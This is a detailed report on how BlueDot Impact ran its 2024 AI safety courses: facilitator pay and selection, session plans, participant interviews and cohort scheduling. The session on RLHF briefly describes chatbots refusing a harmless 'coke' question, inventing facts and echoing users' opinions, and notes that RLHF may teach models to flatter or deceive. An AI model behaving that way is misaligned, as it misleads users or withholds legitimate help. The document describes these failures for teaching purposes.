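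Even a good comparison with rejected applicants couldn't separate the effect of facilitators from the rest of the course. Participants also had Ngo's reading list, a project and a network of people with the same interests. Even a participant with a poor facilitator could have received some of the job offers, which came through a database of participants who had agreed to share their details with employers. Jamie B credits the database with an offer from the research organisation Rethink Priorities and two from Open Philanthropy, one of which led to a hire.

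The organisers would have had to assign facilitators to cohorts at random and then follow the participants' careers to measure the facilitators' contribution. Instead, they grouped people by background, and in 2021 they had matched the most knowledgeable participants with the most knowledgeable facilitators. If more people from those cohorts went on to work in AI safety, their facilitators would look effective even if the discussions had made no difference.

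## 2024: Standard pay and facilitators with five to ten groups

In early 2024 BlueDot Impact began hiring Teaching Fellows, facilitators on short-term contracts who each led five to ten cohorts in a round. It also kept its standard facilitators, who usually led one or two. A Teaching Fellow with ten cohorts of seven saw 70 participants a week and spent 20 hours on calls, which made the largest contracts close to full-time jobs. BlueDot Impact said it created the role to run bigger courses and improve discussions.

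The shortage of facilitators that had held back the 2022 round never fully ended. In *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Adam Jones (2024) wrote that the number of facilitators had usually limited the number of places, and had done so again that March. He listed Teaching Fellows among the changes that raised that limit. BlueDot Impact hoped to train about 3,000 people in 2024 and 5,000 in 2025, and wrote in a June 2024 appeal to donors that it would need more full-time Teaching Fellows to do so.

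BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment Teaching Fellow*, an advert for the round that began in June, offered 15 to 30 hours of work a week for 16 weeks. Fellows would also help the course designer improve the curriculum and session plans, and offer participants individual calls. BlueDot Impact planned to run its courses back to back, so a fellow who did well could stay on all year. A month later, its *AI Governance Teaching Fellow* advert offered the same terms for the governance course.

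### Requirements and selection

BlueDot Impact ran its AI courses under the name AI Safety Fundamentals. It required standard facilitators to know the curriculum, speak fluent English, have equipment that worked well for video calls, and have a current or past job in a relevant area such as machine learning research, public policy or corporate governance. Skill in leading discussions, research experience in AI safety and contacts in the field helped an application but were not required. The requirements were stricter than those of the 2022 round.

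The June advert stated a preference for people who had facilitated before and understood machine learning well, and it encouraged applications from people who did not meet every criterion. BlueDot Impact's later advert, *Teaching Fellow, AI Alignment*, required applicants to be able to ask good questions and moderate a discussion. This stricter requirement was sensible, given how many participants depended on each fellow.

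Applicants for the June round filled in a form that took less than 20 minutes, had a 40-minute interview and gave references. The later adverts list a 30-minute interview and don't mention references. They also describe the interview, in which the candidate hosted a practice session while the interviewers played the participants. EA Cambridge had used similar role-play in 2021, but only to train people it had already chosen. Fellowship applications closed two weeks before the main deadline, so a candidate who was too late for the fellowship could still apply to be a standard facilitator.

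Half an hour of role-play can show how a candidate handles a silent group or a participant who won't stop talking, but much less about how they will run their tenth session of the week or whether they will last 16 weeks. BlueDot Impact's reviews of its 2024 alignment courses do not compare facilitators' interview performance with later feedback from participants. Its record in choosing participants is a reason for some caution, since Jones found that in the March round 14% of the applicants with the highest rating went on to submit a high-quality project, compared with 12% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. A practice session may predict performance better than an application form does, because it is much closer to the actual job.

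One question on the facilitator application form asked how much of the course content applicants were "familiar with", and was meant to screen out people who knew very little. Jones (2024) writes in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that it confused everyone he interviewed and did little to help him judge applications, so he deleted it. BlueDot Impact did make decisions faster in the March round, answering 81% of facilitator applications within two days of the deadline, whereas applicants to earlier courses had waited more than two weeks.

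### Two weeks of training

Facilitators trained for two weeks before the course. Each week, they studied independently for two hours and joined a two-hour group discussion hosted by BlueDot Impact's staff. The training covered how to run a discussion but not AI safety, which facilitators were expected to know already. The group discussions were half an hour longer than those Saeri and Noetel had designed the year before.

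BlueDot Impact's *Facilitating Sessions*, an undated outline of one training unit, lists 45 minutes of core reading, including a facilitator's handbook, a guide to questioning techniques for teachers and an FAQ page. Optional readings cover difficult behaviour in groups and the difference between an instructor and a facilitator.

*Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) explains that BlueDot Impact changed the training after the March round to tell facilitators explicitly that they could lengthen or shorten activities to suit their cohort. Small cohorts had asked for more whole-group discussion, and large ones for more time in breakout rooms.

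Once the course began, facilitators could go to optional check-ins and ask for help in a shared Slack channel. Some found the volume of messages overwhelming. The course website ran especially slowly for Teaching Fellows, probably because it had to load data on so many participants. Staff partly solved this by sending the Fellows separate lists of their cohorts.

### What a cohort cost

BlueDot Impact paid facilitators by the unit, after the course ended. It paid for three units of training, although it described the training as lasting two weeks.

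| Part of the round | Units | Rate per unit | First cohort | Each further cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3 | £80 | £240 | none |
| Icebreaker | 1 | £60 | £60 | £60 |
| Discussions | 8 | £80 | £640 | £640 |
| Project phase | 4 | £60 | £240 | £240 |
| Total | 16 | | £1,180 | £940 |

Someone with ten cohorts therefore earned £1,180 + (9 × £940) = £9,640. With seven participants in each cohort, the cost per participant was:

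one cohort: £1,180 ÷ 7 = £169

ten cohorts: £9,640 ÷ 70 = £138

The £31 difference comes entirely from training one person instead of ten. It is small compared with the savings BlueDot Impact expected elsewhere. In its appeal to donors, the organisation forecast that the total cost per student would fall from £1,200 in 2023 to £550 in 2024. Facilitators' pay would then make up between a quarter and a third of the total.

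The saving is modest because BlueDot Impact paid the full £80 for every discussion, even when the facilitator had already prepared the same material for another cohort. Two similar programmes cut the rate sharply for additional cohorts. AI Safety, Ethics and Society offered these rates for its November 2025 round. EA Virtual Programs adjusts pay for the local cost of living, and its recruitment page, *Facilitating Virtual Programs*, gives the example of a professional in Oxford.

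| Programme | First cohort | Each further cohort | Further as share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, 2024 | £1,180 | £940 | 80% |
| EA Virtual Programs, Oxford | $848 | $424 | 50% |
| AI Safety, Ethics and Society | $1,500 | $500 | 33% |

If BlueDot Impact had paid a third of its first-cohort rate for each further cohort, ten cohorts would have cost £4,720, about half what it did pay. But few people would have made a living from that. At the actual rates, a fellow who led ten cohorts in each of three rounds a year would earn just under £29,000, which probably helped BlueDot Impact attract people who would treat facilitation as their main job. By 2026 it too paid less for further groups, at $150 a session compared with $250 for the first, according to its *Facilitate our courses*.

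Facilitators could lose money if attendance was poor, because BlueDot Impact adjusted their pay if it disbanded a cohort. Someone whose only cohort closed after four of the eight discussions would lose £560, nearly half their total pay, but could earn some of it back by covering other people's sessions.

### Where £27 to £40 an hour came from

BlueDot Impact advertised the pay as equivalent to £27–40 an hour, and said it had based the range on data from earlier facilitators about how long the work took. The same page put the workload at about five hours a week for 14 weeks, which gives a much lower figure:

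£1,180 ÷ (5 hours × 14 weeks) = £16.86 an hour

Five hours is a little too high as an average, because a training week took four hours and a project week only two or three. Counting each part separately lowers the total to about 60 hours and raises the rate to just under £20 an hour, which still leaves a large gap.

The advertised range matches the pay for a single discussion unit, divided by three hours at one end and two at the other:

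£80 ÷ 3 hours = £26.67 an hour

£80 ÷ 2 hours = £40 an hour

BlueDot Impact's *Teaching Fellow, AI Governance*, an advert for a round starting in January 2025, gives the same range, two to three hours per cohort per week, as its estimate of the time needed. The call alone took two hours, so the £27 hourly rate left one hour a week for everything else and the £40 rate left none. The page for standard facilitators allowed three hours outside the call, which would lower the pay for a discussion week to £16 an hour.

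BlueDot Impact said that the rate depended on how well facilitators knew the material and how many cohorts they took. The next table shows how far extra cohorts could close the gap. In both columns, the facilitator spends two hours a week reviewing the curriculum, however many cohorts they have. Other preparation and administration take one hour a week per cohort in the first column and one hour a week in total in the second.

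| Cohorts | Hourly pay if the other hour recurs | Hourly pay if one hour covers all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £16 | £16 |
| 2 | £20 | £23 |
| 5 | £24 | £31 |
| 10 | £25 | £35 |

Even ten cohorts do not bring the rate up to £27 if the hour recurs, but three are enough if one hour covers everything. The time needed is probably in between, since a facilitator can prepare the activities once but has to answer messages from every participant. The advertised range was realistic for an experienced facilitator with several cohorts and little to do between calls, but a newcomer with one cohort who did all the suggested preparation would have earned far less per hour.

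Other evidence on working time also supports the lower figures. Facilitators reported 2.6 hours a week in summer 2021. Adding a two-hour call makes 4.6 hours, or about £17 an hour at the 2024 rate for a discussion. The June 2024 advert for Teaching Fellows listed 15 to 30 hours a week for 16 weeks, which works out at about £20 an hour for both five and ten cohorts. The £800 stipend of 2022 came to £25 an hour on the hours advertised then. A facilitator with one cohort earned £380 more in 2024 but committed to roughly twice as many hours.

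BlueDot Impact seems to have copied the range from one advert to the next without recalculating it. The same range appears in *Teaching Fellow, AI Safety*, its advert for five-day courses. That advert also reuses the pay table for the 16-week fellowship, but labels the amounts as weekly pay. Five cohorts meeting for two hours a day would take 50 hours of calls over the five days, and £4,940 for that would be about £99 an hour, so the table was almost certainly a mistake.

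### Do people with more cohorts teach better?

In its June 2024 advert, BlueDot Impact wrote that facilitators with several cohorts tended to give participants a better learning experience, be better equipped to help them have an impact afterwards, and provide more nuanced feedback on the curriculum. In later adverts, it made the same three claims about Teaching Fellows compared with standard facilitators.

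Running several groups may have helped fellows improve faster. A fellow whose question got a blank response on Monday could reword it on Tuesday, while someone with one cohort had to wait for the next round. Fellows also worked closely with the course designer, who could explain what an activity was for and change it if it kept failing. BlueDot Impact has credited the fellows' regular practice and specialised training, as well as the practice session it used to select them.

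But neither the adverts nor the reviews of the two alignment rounds in 2024 include a rating or any other figure to support the claims. After the March round, 20% of the responses to the end-of-course survey named knowledgeable and friendly facilitators among the most valuable things about the course. Jones did not separate the responses by how many cohorts the facilitator led.

BlueDot Impact had advertised the fellowship for the June round. Its review of that round contains no facilitator ratings, but reports that the share of participants who submitted a project rose from 36% in the March round to 50% in June, while attendance at the eighth session fell from 71% to 67%. BlueDot Impact thought that changes to the project phase, including new templates and keeping people in the same cohort, might explain the rise in submissions, and that an extra week of discussions might explain the fall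 in attendance. Having more Teaching Fellows could have contributed to either change, but the overall figures aren't enough to tell.

Ratings alone would not show whether running more cohorts made facilitators better, because facilitators with many cohorts also differed from the others in other ways. BlueDot Impact preferred fellows who had facilitated before, and watched them lead a practice session before hiring them. People who enjoyed facilitating and were good at it were also more likely to ask for extra cohorts, and organisers would probably not have given five cohorts to someone who had struggled with one. Fellows could therefore have had better ratings from their very first session, in which case giving a standard facilitator nine more cohorts might have tired them out without improving their facilitation.

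BlueDot Impact could have learned more by comparing each fellow's sessions within a week. If the fifth cohort to discuss a topic consistently rated its session higher than the first did, practice would be a plausible explanation, provided the session plan stayed the same and the cohorts were similar. Lower ratings from the ninth and tenth cohorts would suggest fatigue. Comparing fellows with standard facilitators would require many fellows as well as many participants. Ten fellows might receive 700 ratings, but two or three exceptional fellows could account for the whole result.

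### What the course could lose

Most people who already have a job can't take on another 15 to 30 hours of work a week. BlueDot Impact told standard facilitators that they could fit the role around full-time work or study, so a researcher at an AI company could lead a cohort on Wednesday evenings. Leading ten cohorts would leave that researcher little time for research. A course that relied only on Teaching Fellows would lose most of its facilitators who work in the field, along with their knowledge of unpublished work and of who was hiring. BlueDot Impact limited this loss by keeping both roles.

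Each fellow with ten cohorts also took the place of up to ten people who could have learned something from leading one. BlueDot Impact emphasised on its recruitment page that facilitators practised explaining technical subjects to newcomers, which is useful preparation for policy work, looked up answers to questions that had stumped them, and met participants who might become colleagues. Reynolds, who led cohorts in 2022 and 2023, had given much the same reasons for facilitating. If facilitating is a form of training for the field, a course with fewer facilitators trains fewer people, even with the same number of participants.

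Fellows also had less time for each participant. BlueDot Impact expected them to offer individual calls, but based their pay on the number of sessions. Half-hour calls with 70 participants would take 35 hours, more than a full week's work on the largest contract. But seeing so many participants helped fellows compare them. After each course, BlueDot Impact asked facilitators to name especially promising people, and Jones noted a fair amount of variation in how they did so. A fellow with 70 participants would at least judge them all by the same standard, though one with poor judgement would misjudge more people.

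After the March round, one facilitator told BlueDot Impact that they would have liked a certificate for facilitating the course, like the ones participants received. Jones called this a very low-cost way to recognise facilitators' work. A certificate would matter most to people with a single cohort, who earned the least per hour and often hoped the experience would help them find a job in the field.

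## 2024: Written session plans and what participants said about the discussions

In 2024, Teaching Fellows with ten cohorts and facilitators with one all used the same session plans, which scheduled nearly every minute. In 2021, facilitators had received only general tips and prompts, and much of what happened in a session depended on who led it.

With a common plan, a participant who missed Tuesday's session could join another cohort on Thursday and do the same activities. If an activity did not work, the course designer could fix it once for every cohort.

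BlueDot Impact also changed the course so that every discussion session had its own readings and exercises. The March 2024 alignment course had begun with machine learning readings that had no session of their own and were set for the same week as the icebreaker. Participants confused the two, so for the June round BlueDot Impact moved the essential readings into the first week of discussions.

### One session, minute by minute

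BlueDot Impact revised its session plans for June but intended few large changes to the course, so the March plans are probably a fair guide to how the June sessions ran. The third March session was about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a language model to give responses that people rate highly. It also covered constitutional AI, a variant in which an AI system does much of the judging, using written principles. Before the session, participants planned how they would use RLHF to build an assistant that writes in the style of Wikipedia.

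The times below come from BlueDot Impact's plan and assume that each activity starts as soon as the one before it ends.

| Time | Activity | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Write down questions about the readings | Alone |
| 0:05 | Read and comment on other people's questions | Alone |
| 0:08 | Discuss the main questions | Whole group |
| 0:20 | One participant summarises constitutional AI | Whole group |
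| 0:24 | Write from memory how to build the Wikipedia assistant | Alone |
| 0:28 | Compare answers and look for gaps | Pairs |
| 0:38 | Discuss what the pairs found | Whole group |
| 0:48 | Write down one takeaway | Alone |
| 0:50 | Break | |
| 0:55 | Choose a known problem with RLHF and guess its cause | Alone |
| 1:02 | Explain the guess to a partner | Pairs |
| 1:09 | Look for remedies with a different partner | Pairs |
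| 1:16 | Try to make a real chatbot show the problem | Alone |
| 1:23 | Discuss causes, remedies and results | Whole group |
| 1:35 | Write down takeaways and feedback | Alone |
| 1:40 | Discuss takeaways and the next session | Whole group |

Seven minutes are left over for moving between rooms and running late, and the session ends at 1:50.

Participants wrote in a shared document, each in their own row of a table. Eight people could answer at once, and the facilitator could see what the quiet ones thought before anyone spoke. While comparing their plans for the assistant, pairs also considered what they would do if nobody available knew Wikipedia's 50,000-word style guide well.

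For the second half, participants chose from ten problems. In one, a chatbot refused to say where to get coke because it confused cola with cocaine. In others, chatbots made things up, repeated the user's opinions back to them, or kept rhyming when they wrote poetry. When BlueDot Impact checked the exercise beforehand, it could reproduce eight of the ten problems with the version of ChatGPT available that March.

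Teachers call the sequence from 0:24 to 0:48 think-pair-share, in which people think alone, discuss their ideas in pairs, and then share them with the group. BlueDot Impact used it at least once in each of the first five sessions. An optional reading in *Effective Learning*, a unit of BlueDot Impact's facilitator training, is about how well the technique works.

People get much more time to talk in pairs. The plan has 24 minutes of discussion in pairs, which gives each person about 12 minutes to speak. It also has 41 minutes of whole-group discussion, which gives each of eight participants about five minutes, and less once the facilitator has spoken. In a cohort of four, each would get about ten minutes. This may be why small cohorts asked for more whole-group discussion and large ones for more time in breakout rooms.

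The misalignment case studies in the second session used BlueDot Impact's other regular format, teach-swap-explain, in which partners teach each other a topic and then explain to the group what they learned. The fourth session used the same format for scalable oversight, meaning ways to help people supervise AI systems on tasks that are hard for people to judge. Each participant researched one approach beforehand and paired with someone who had researched another. After someone explained their partner's approach to the group, the partner said whether the explanation was accurate.

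That last check can reveal that the teacher misunderstood the paper or that the learner misunderstood the teacher. But the plan had time for only two to four people to explain what they had learned. In a cohort of eight, the other four to six went unchecked unless the facilitator happened to overhear them in the breakout rooms.

### Testing the plan on a lead cohort

A few cohorts, called lead cohorts, held each session some days before the others. In the March round, the first lead cohort met on 27 February, five days before the course officially began. BlueDot Impact's staff watched recordings of these sessions and read participants' comments in the shared documents. They could then correct the plan before most cohorts used it.

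One such correction was to the activity in which participants vote on statements about AI. People in the lead cohorts agreed too often to have much to discuss. Jones tried other statements over the following week but still thought the list needed more controversial ones.

When staff reviewed the recordings, they also noticed how much poor sound spoiled a discussion. BlueDot Impact offered to pay for better microphones, and seven participants claimed a total of £261.39. Jones had the impression that the lead cohorts sounded better afterwards, but he did not measure it.

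BlueDot Impact told facilitators to copy the activities into their cohort's document just before their session, because staff kept editing the plans during the week. Sessions ran from Sunday to Saturday, so a cohort that met on Saturday might use a better version than one that met on Sunday. BlueDot Impact accepted some variation between cohorts so that it could fix problems quickly.

A lead cohort is good for finding confusing instructions and activities that take twice as long as planned. It is less useful for judging whether a question will start a good discussion, because a dull conversation may be due to the question, the facilitator or the people who came that day. Jones concluded from the whole round that people seemed to have more productive discussions when asked how to improve a proposal than when asked why it might fail or whether it was any good. He added prompts asking how to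 improve a proposal to the session plans, along with extra guidance for facilitators.

### How far facilitators could depart from the plan

BlueDot Impact let facilitators adapt the plans and left some decisions to the cohort. At the icebreaker, for example, participants spent ten minutes proposing and agreeing on rules for their discussions, such as how to signal that they wanted to speak and how much preparation to expect of one another.

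After complaints in 2% of responses to the March survey that sessions felt rushed, Jones cut some less important parts of activities to leave more time for open discussion. He also reminded facilitators to use their judgement about when to move on.

A later guide on BlueDot Impact's blog, by a facilitator on its biosecurity course, gives examples of this judgement that don't require changing the activities. He starts the timers in the session document but changes them if a discussion is going particularly well. If someone talks for more than a minute or two, he raises a virtual hand to signal that they should finish, and if that fails, he summarises their point and calls on the next person. He also writes his own answers to the exercises before each session, which makes it easier to challenge other people's.

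Participants in the June 2024 alignment course wanted the same flexibility. They preferred facilitators who let a good discussion run over a little and cut a poor one short to those who followed the timer exactly, provided the session did not overrun by much. But participants also described sessions in which the facilitator or the group had ignored the instructions, and these sessions tended to be less active.

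### The June 2024 interviews

Around the tenth week of the June course, BlueDot Impact interviewed participants to follow up on earlier comments about the discussion sessions. It chose people with different levels of technical knowledge but does not say how many it spoke to. It also invited several people who had dropped out, but none replied, so everyone interviewed had completed the discussion phase.

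Nearly all the interviewees had done every compulsory reading each week, and BlueDot Impact warned that this was unlikely to be true of participants in general. The interviews did not include anyone who had left the course early because the discussions were poor. Adam Jones, whom BlueDot Impact's *Blog* names as the author of the summary, had also developed the curriculum, so some participants may have softened their criticism. The interviews give useful detail about what helped or annoyed people, but they are a poor guide to how common those experiences were.

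The plans already included some of what participants valued. Participants liked having time to gather their thoughts before speaking, and they said breakout rooms kept them engaged and helped them get to know one another. A good icebreaker made them more willing to risk a wrong answer. In the March version, the icebreaker session included four rounds of six-minute conversations in pairs, and BlueDot Impact gave facilitators a spreadsheet to avoid matching the same people twice.

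Other things they valued depended more on the facilitator:

- Good facilitators summarised people's points clearly, which made the speakers feel heard and helped everyone else follow.
- They asked a direct question of anyone who had not spoken for a while.
- They knew the subject well enough to suggest papers that bore on a discussion or on someone's project.
- They commented on what participants had written in the session document and in their project proposals.
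- They started from what a participant already understood and led them towards the right answer.
- When someone repeated a company's account of its own work, they asked whether the person believed it.

A written plan can remind facilitators to do most of these things. In the March plan for the session on mechanistic interpretability (the study of what happens inside an AI model), BlueDot Impact told facilitators to have each participant in turn answer part of a question. But a plan can't give facilitators knowledge of the research literature, or the time outside the call to comment on eight people's writing. Teaching Fellows, who might have had 70 participants, had the least time for this.

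Several participants said they had not wanted to feel stupid when they could not follow the technical readings, and that it helped when a facilitator reassured them or another participant admitted to struggling. One participant sent the facilitator written questions before each session and found this very helpful, but stopped when work became busier.

### What went badly

In some cohorts, members hesitated to offer answers and had little contact between sessions. BlueDot Impact thought the liveliest sessions were partly due to the facilitator's encouragement and partly to who was in the cohort. All cohorts had the same questions, so the session plan cannot explain why some answered them eagerly and others hardly at all.

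Pairs worked less well for very technical material, because sometimes neither partner knew the right answer. Participants said that when they were confused, others in their cohort often were too, and that the facilitator was the most useful person to ask. They found the sessions on RLHF and mechanistic interpretability hardest.

In March, BlueDot Impact had warned facilitators that the material on both topics might confuse people and had told them to visit the breakout rooms. But a cohort of eight working in pairs fills four rooms, so the facilitator can spend at most two and a half minutes in each during a ten-minute exercise. A pair may have a wrong idea for most of the exercise before anyone corrects it.

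Most of the interviewees used AI chatbots to explain difficult papers, often by uploading the paper and asking for simpler language. The explanation was sometimes wrong, particularly when they had not uploaded the paper, and they realised this only in the session. This is a good reason to have a knowledgeable person present, since two participants who had both relied on a wrong explanation might only have made each other more confident in it.

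Most people named teach-swap-explain and the discussions of agree-or-disagree statements as their favourite activities. They said having to teach something made everyone prepare properly and gave them a chance to research a topic nobody else had covered. One person disliked teach-swap-explain because others in the cohort had not researched their case studies in much depth or had chosen the same ones.

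Facilitators can prevent duplicate choices fairly easily. The biosecurity facilitator has participants divide up the options at the end of the previous session, and asks again in a reminder two days before the next. Unprepared participants are a harder problem. He used to let them listen in silence, but found that this still disrupted the session and that they often came unprepared again. He now asks them to reschedule, which protects the other participants but could lead some people to miss the topic.

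### Explaining RLHF eight weeks later

BlueDot Impact also used the interviews to check what people remembered. It asked participants to explain RLHF as well as they could, about eight weeks after they had studied it. The answer it hoped for had four steps:

1. People compare different responses by a model to the same prompt.
2. After many comparisons, each response receives a score, as chess players do from their results against one another.
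3. A separate reward model learns to predict those scores.
4. Developers train the original model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with some limit on how much the original can change.

Most people gave an accurate but vague account. They knew that developers start with a model trained on text from the internet, collect people's feedback on its responses, and use that feedback to get more of the responses people like. They could also explain the main weakness, which is that people often prefer answers that flatter them or only look correct, so the model may learn to flatter or deceive. Some mentioned the scores, the reward model or the final training step, but few could explain in detail how the feedback changed the model.

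Participants may have remembered RLHF's weaknesses better because the sessions spent more time on them. The March version had 38 minutes on problems with RLHF and only four on writing out from memory how to use it. But broad ideas are also easier to remember than a sequence of technical steps. Some participants said they recalled a diagram from the readings when they answered, so at least part of what they knew came from outside the discussions.

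BlueDot Impact did not ask people what they knew about RLHF before the course, and had no comparison group that had only done the readings. The check therefore shows that people who stayed on the course could outline the method two months later, but not how much of that they had learned from the sessions. That outline may be enough for a policy analyst, but someone who wants to do research on RLHF would need the missing steps.

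Participants said discussion had helped them see, when they had to explain an idea to someone else, that they understood it less well than they had thought. One compared the readings to a vocabulary list and the exercises and sessions to speaking the language. These accounts fit the reasoning behind BlueDot Impact's two regular formats, since both require people to put ideas into their own words.

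### Comments at the end of the course

BlueDot Impact sent its March survey to everyone it had accepted, including people who had left early. It asked them open questions about what had been most valuable and what had not been great. Half of the responses to the first question mentioned the group discussions, and 63% mentioned the readings and exercises. BlueDot Impact does not say how many people responded. Because the questions were open, people who didn't mention the discussions may still have liked them.

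Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, reports, without giving percentages, that many people in the next round again praised the discussions. They said the sessions helped them understand the material, meet other participants, and keep up with the reading. Most interviewees also said that learning in a group had motivated them to continue.

These benefits depend on the session plan to different degrees. The plan's questions and activities probably contribute a good deal to understanding, but people can make contacts in almost any small group that lets them talk in pairs. Knowing that seven others will notice if you haven't done the reading may be enough for accountability, even if the plan is mediocre. High praise for the discussions is therefore weak evidence that the plans were good.

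A couple of people said the sessions became repetitive towards the end because they reused the same formats. Jones decided to keep think-pair-share and teach-swap-explain because he thought they taught the concepts very well, and he did not want to add variety for its own sake when so few people had complained. Familiar formats also save time, because nobody has to explain the rules again. But the people most bored by the repetition may have stopped coming before the final survey, and Jones reports no test of whether a different format would have taught the material better.

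Participants also disagreed about breakout rooms. A few wanted longer ones, others wanted shorter ones, and a few wanted more or fewer of them. There was little criticism of individual sessions, but some participants and a facilitator thought the discussion of AI governance focused too much on the United States or presented Russia too readily as a bad actor. Staff could fix that for every later cohort by rewriting the scenario.

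### The same format in a different course

Participants in BlueDot Impact's AI governance course wanted fewer breakouts and more whole-group discussion. The alignment participants interviewed in 2024 did not ask for this, although both courses had about the same number of breakouts. BlueDot Impact concluded that the difference probably came from the subject or the people taking the course.

That seems plausible, since someone trying to understand how a reward model works can make progress by explaining it to one other person, while people debating whether governments should license AI developers may gain more from hearing seven opinions than one. Cohort size could also explain this, because small groups generally preferred whole-group discussion and BlueDot Impact does not say whether its governance cohorts were smaller. In either case, the best division of time differed between groups, and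 facilitators needed permission to change it.

The plans could give every cohort the same questions in the same order, with time to write and a turn to speak in pairs, but they could not ensure that participants had prepared, that they were willing to speak, or that someone in the room could correct a mistake. Facilitators had some influence over all three. BlueDot Impact still shares its discussion documents and facilitator templates with outside groups, under the terms in its *Running versions of our courses* (2026), but those groups have to find people with the necessary knowledge themselves.

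Nobody has shown how much the plans narrowed the gap between the best and worst cohorts. In 2021, participants' ratings of the discussions had varied more than their ratings of the readings, which left plenty of room for improvement. Measuring the plans' effect would require comparing how much average discussion ratings varied between cohorts before and after BlueDot Impact introduced them, but its 2024 reviews do not report these ratings by cohort.

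## 2024: Forming, changing and closing groups

BlueDot Impact had to keep its cohorts within a fairly narrow range of sizes, because activities in pairs don't work well with three people and nobody gets to say much in a group of twelve. Each cohort had to stay within that range for about three months, while participants fell ill, changed jobs, went on holiday or lost interest. In 2021 and 2022, staff made most of the necessary changes by hand. By the March 2024 alignment course, software handled the routine cases and staff handled the rest.

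### From the availability form to the first meeting

Applicants who received an offer used an online calendar to mark the hours they could keep free. In March 2024, this also confirmed their place for the first time, so staff no longer had to find a cohort for someone who never replied. Most people did this on time. According to Jones, the main difficulty was that some people offered isolated hours when sessions lasted two hours, and BlueDot Impact changed the form to require longer blocks. It decided against giving people more time to respond because it wanted them to start soon after applying. The first lead cohort met 20 days after applications closed in March, and 15 days after they closed in June.

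A new scheduling program then looked for times that suited both participants and facilitators. BlueDot Impact told applicants that it would place them with five to seven people who knew about as much as they did, and a facilitator who knew more. The organisers had aimed for similar groups in 2021. Several former participants asked to use the scheduling program, and BlueDot Impact has published its code.

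In March, 93% of the people who had confirmed a place attended their icebreaker session. Many of those who missed it wrote to explain, including one whose internet had gone down in a storm. The scheduling therefore seems to have worked, although the first meeting is the easiest to attend because nobody has fallen behind on the reading yet.

BlueDot Impact also published advice on sound and offered to pay for microphones, so that participants could hear one another. Participants could claim up to £30 each, and facilitators up to £30 for every cohort they led. The seven claims totalled £261.39, an average of about £37. That is above the limit for participants, so at least one claim was probably from a facilitator with more than one cohort. Nobody complained about sound in the March feedback. With so few claims, the free advice may have helped more people than the money did, but the scheme cost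 so little that it did not need to achieve much to be worthwhile.

### Knowing who came

Participants joined their sessions through a tool that BlueDot Impact had built in 2023. It sent each person to the right Zoom room and recorded their attendance, so staff no longer depended on facilitators to fill in attendance forms. Staff used past attendance to see which cohorts were shrinking, and expected attendance to spot sessions that would be too small.

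Jones used the records to compare participants at different career stages. He counted an absence whenever someone missed their scheduled session, even if they made it up with another cohort later that week. People who switched before their session were not counted as absent.

| Career stage | Average sessions attended | Average absences |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 7.6 | 1.8 |
| Undergraduates | 5.9 | 3.2 |
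| High school students | 4.5 | 3.4 |

Jones thought professionals did better partly because they worked regular hours, while undergraduates' timetables kept changing. Professionals who sign up for an evening course may also be more serious about it than the average undergraduate.

On these averages, professionals missed about 19% of their sessions and undergraduates about 35%. In a cohort of eight, six or seven professionals would therefore typically attend a session, compared with about five undergraduates. Matching people by experience made this worse for the undergraduates because it put many of the least reliable participants in the same cohorts. An organiser who keeps matching by experience could start undergraduate cohorts with one or two extra members.

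### Switching to another cohort

A participant who could not make their usual session could pick another one on the course website. The software updated the records and added the person to the new cohort's calendar event and Slack channel. Participants could switch as often as they liked and had between 10 and 30 cohorts to choose from, depending on the size of the course.

The course week ran from Sunday to Saturday, so its two weekend days fell on different weekends. Someone who was free only at weekends and usually came on Sunday could go away for that weekend and attend the following Saturday instead. If the week had run from Monday to Sunday, they would have missed the session.

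BlueDot Impact received 1,052 switching requests during the March round, and staff had to handle 15% of them, or about 158. A manual switch had taken five to ten minutes in early 2023. At that rate, all 1,052 switches would have taken 88 to 175 hours, and the 158 would have taken 13 to 26 hours.

The real saving was probably smaller, because the software handled the easy requests. Participants usually asked staff for help when none of the sessions on offer suited them. Staff then had to choose between a cohort that was already full and one whose members knew much more or much less than the participant, and sometimes there was no good option. Other requests reached staff only because the switching tool had broken or was too slow to show the available sessions. Questions about switching were also the most common type among the roughly 550 emails and Slack messages staff handled during the round.

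Later in the round, BlueDot Impact began to require a reason with each request for a manual switch and explained on the website why these switches were difficult. Requests fell quite a bit. Jones thought the change was worthwhile but accepted that some people may have skipped the session instead of asking for help.

### Why a larger round is easier to balance

BlueDot Impact usually capped cohorts at eight or nine people. It raised the cap when many participants needed to be moved manually to another cohort, and set a much lower one for the project phase, when people seemed to benefit from longer conversations with the facilitator. Starting cohorts near the cap allowed for some people to stop attending. If 71% of participants are still attending at the end of the discussions, a cohort that started with eight will have five or six people, and one that started with five will have three or four.

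Jones found attendance easier to manage in March than in earlier rounds because the course was larger. Suppose that a participant has a one in ten chance of being able to join any other cohort, given its meeting time and the places left:

10 cohorts: 1 − 0.9⁹ = 61% chance of at least one suitable alternative

30 cohorts: 1 − 0.9²⁹ = 95%

These chances are not independent, because many cohorts meet on weekday evenings and someone who is busy on one evening may be busy on others. But a larger course still has an advantage, including when staff need to place the members of a cohort that is closing. Its staff can insist on healthy cohort sizes because people can move to another cohort.

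Matching by experience reduces this advantage. If a course divides 30 cohorts equally among three levels and lets people switch only within their own level, each participant has nine alternatives, and the chance of finding a suitable one falls back to 61%. BlueDot Impact could relax the matching for a single week with little harm, since a beginner can learn something from one evening with more advanced people, but matching matters more for a permanent move.

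### Removing people who had stopped coming

In March, BlueDot Impact began automatically removing anyone who missed two sessions in a row. Staff had previously removed people by hand, but not very actively. Removing absent members gives organisers an accurate list, though it does not make sessions any fuller. If four of a cohort's eight members have left without telling anyone, the switching tool counts the cohort as full when it has room for four more people.

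A bug made the system remove some participants who should have stayed and email them that they were off the course. BlueDot Impact noticed this fairly late. The participants were confused, many of them wrote in, and staff spent a lot of time correcting the errors. Very few of the people who were removed correctly complained.

Jones looked for signs that the rule had worked. Many participants left at the start of the project phase, so they would have missed the first two project sessions. The system should then have taken them off the list before the third, causing a sharp fall in recorded absences. Absences fell by only 3%, and Jones suspected that the bug had also kept people on the course whom the rule should have removed.

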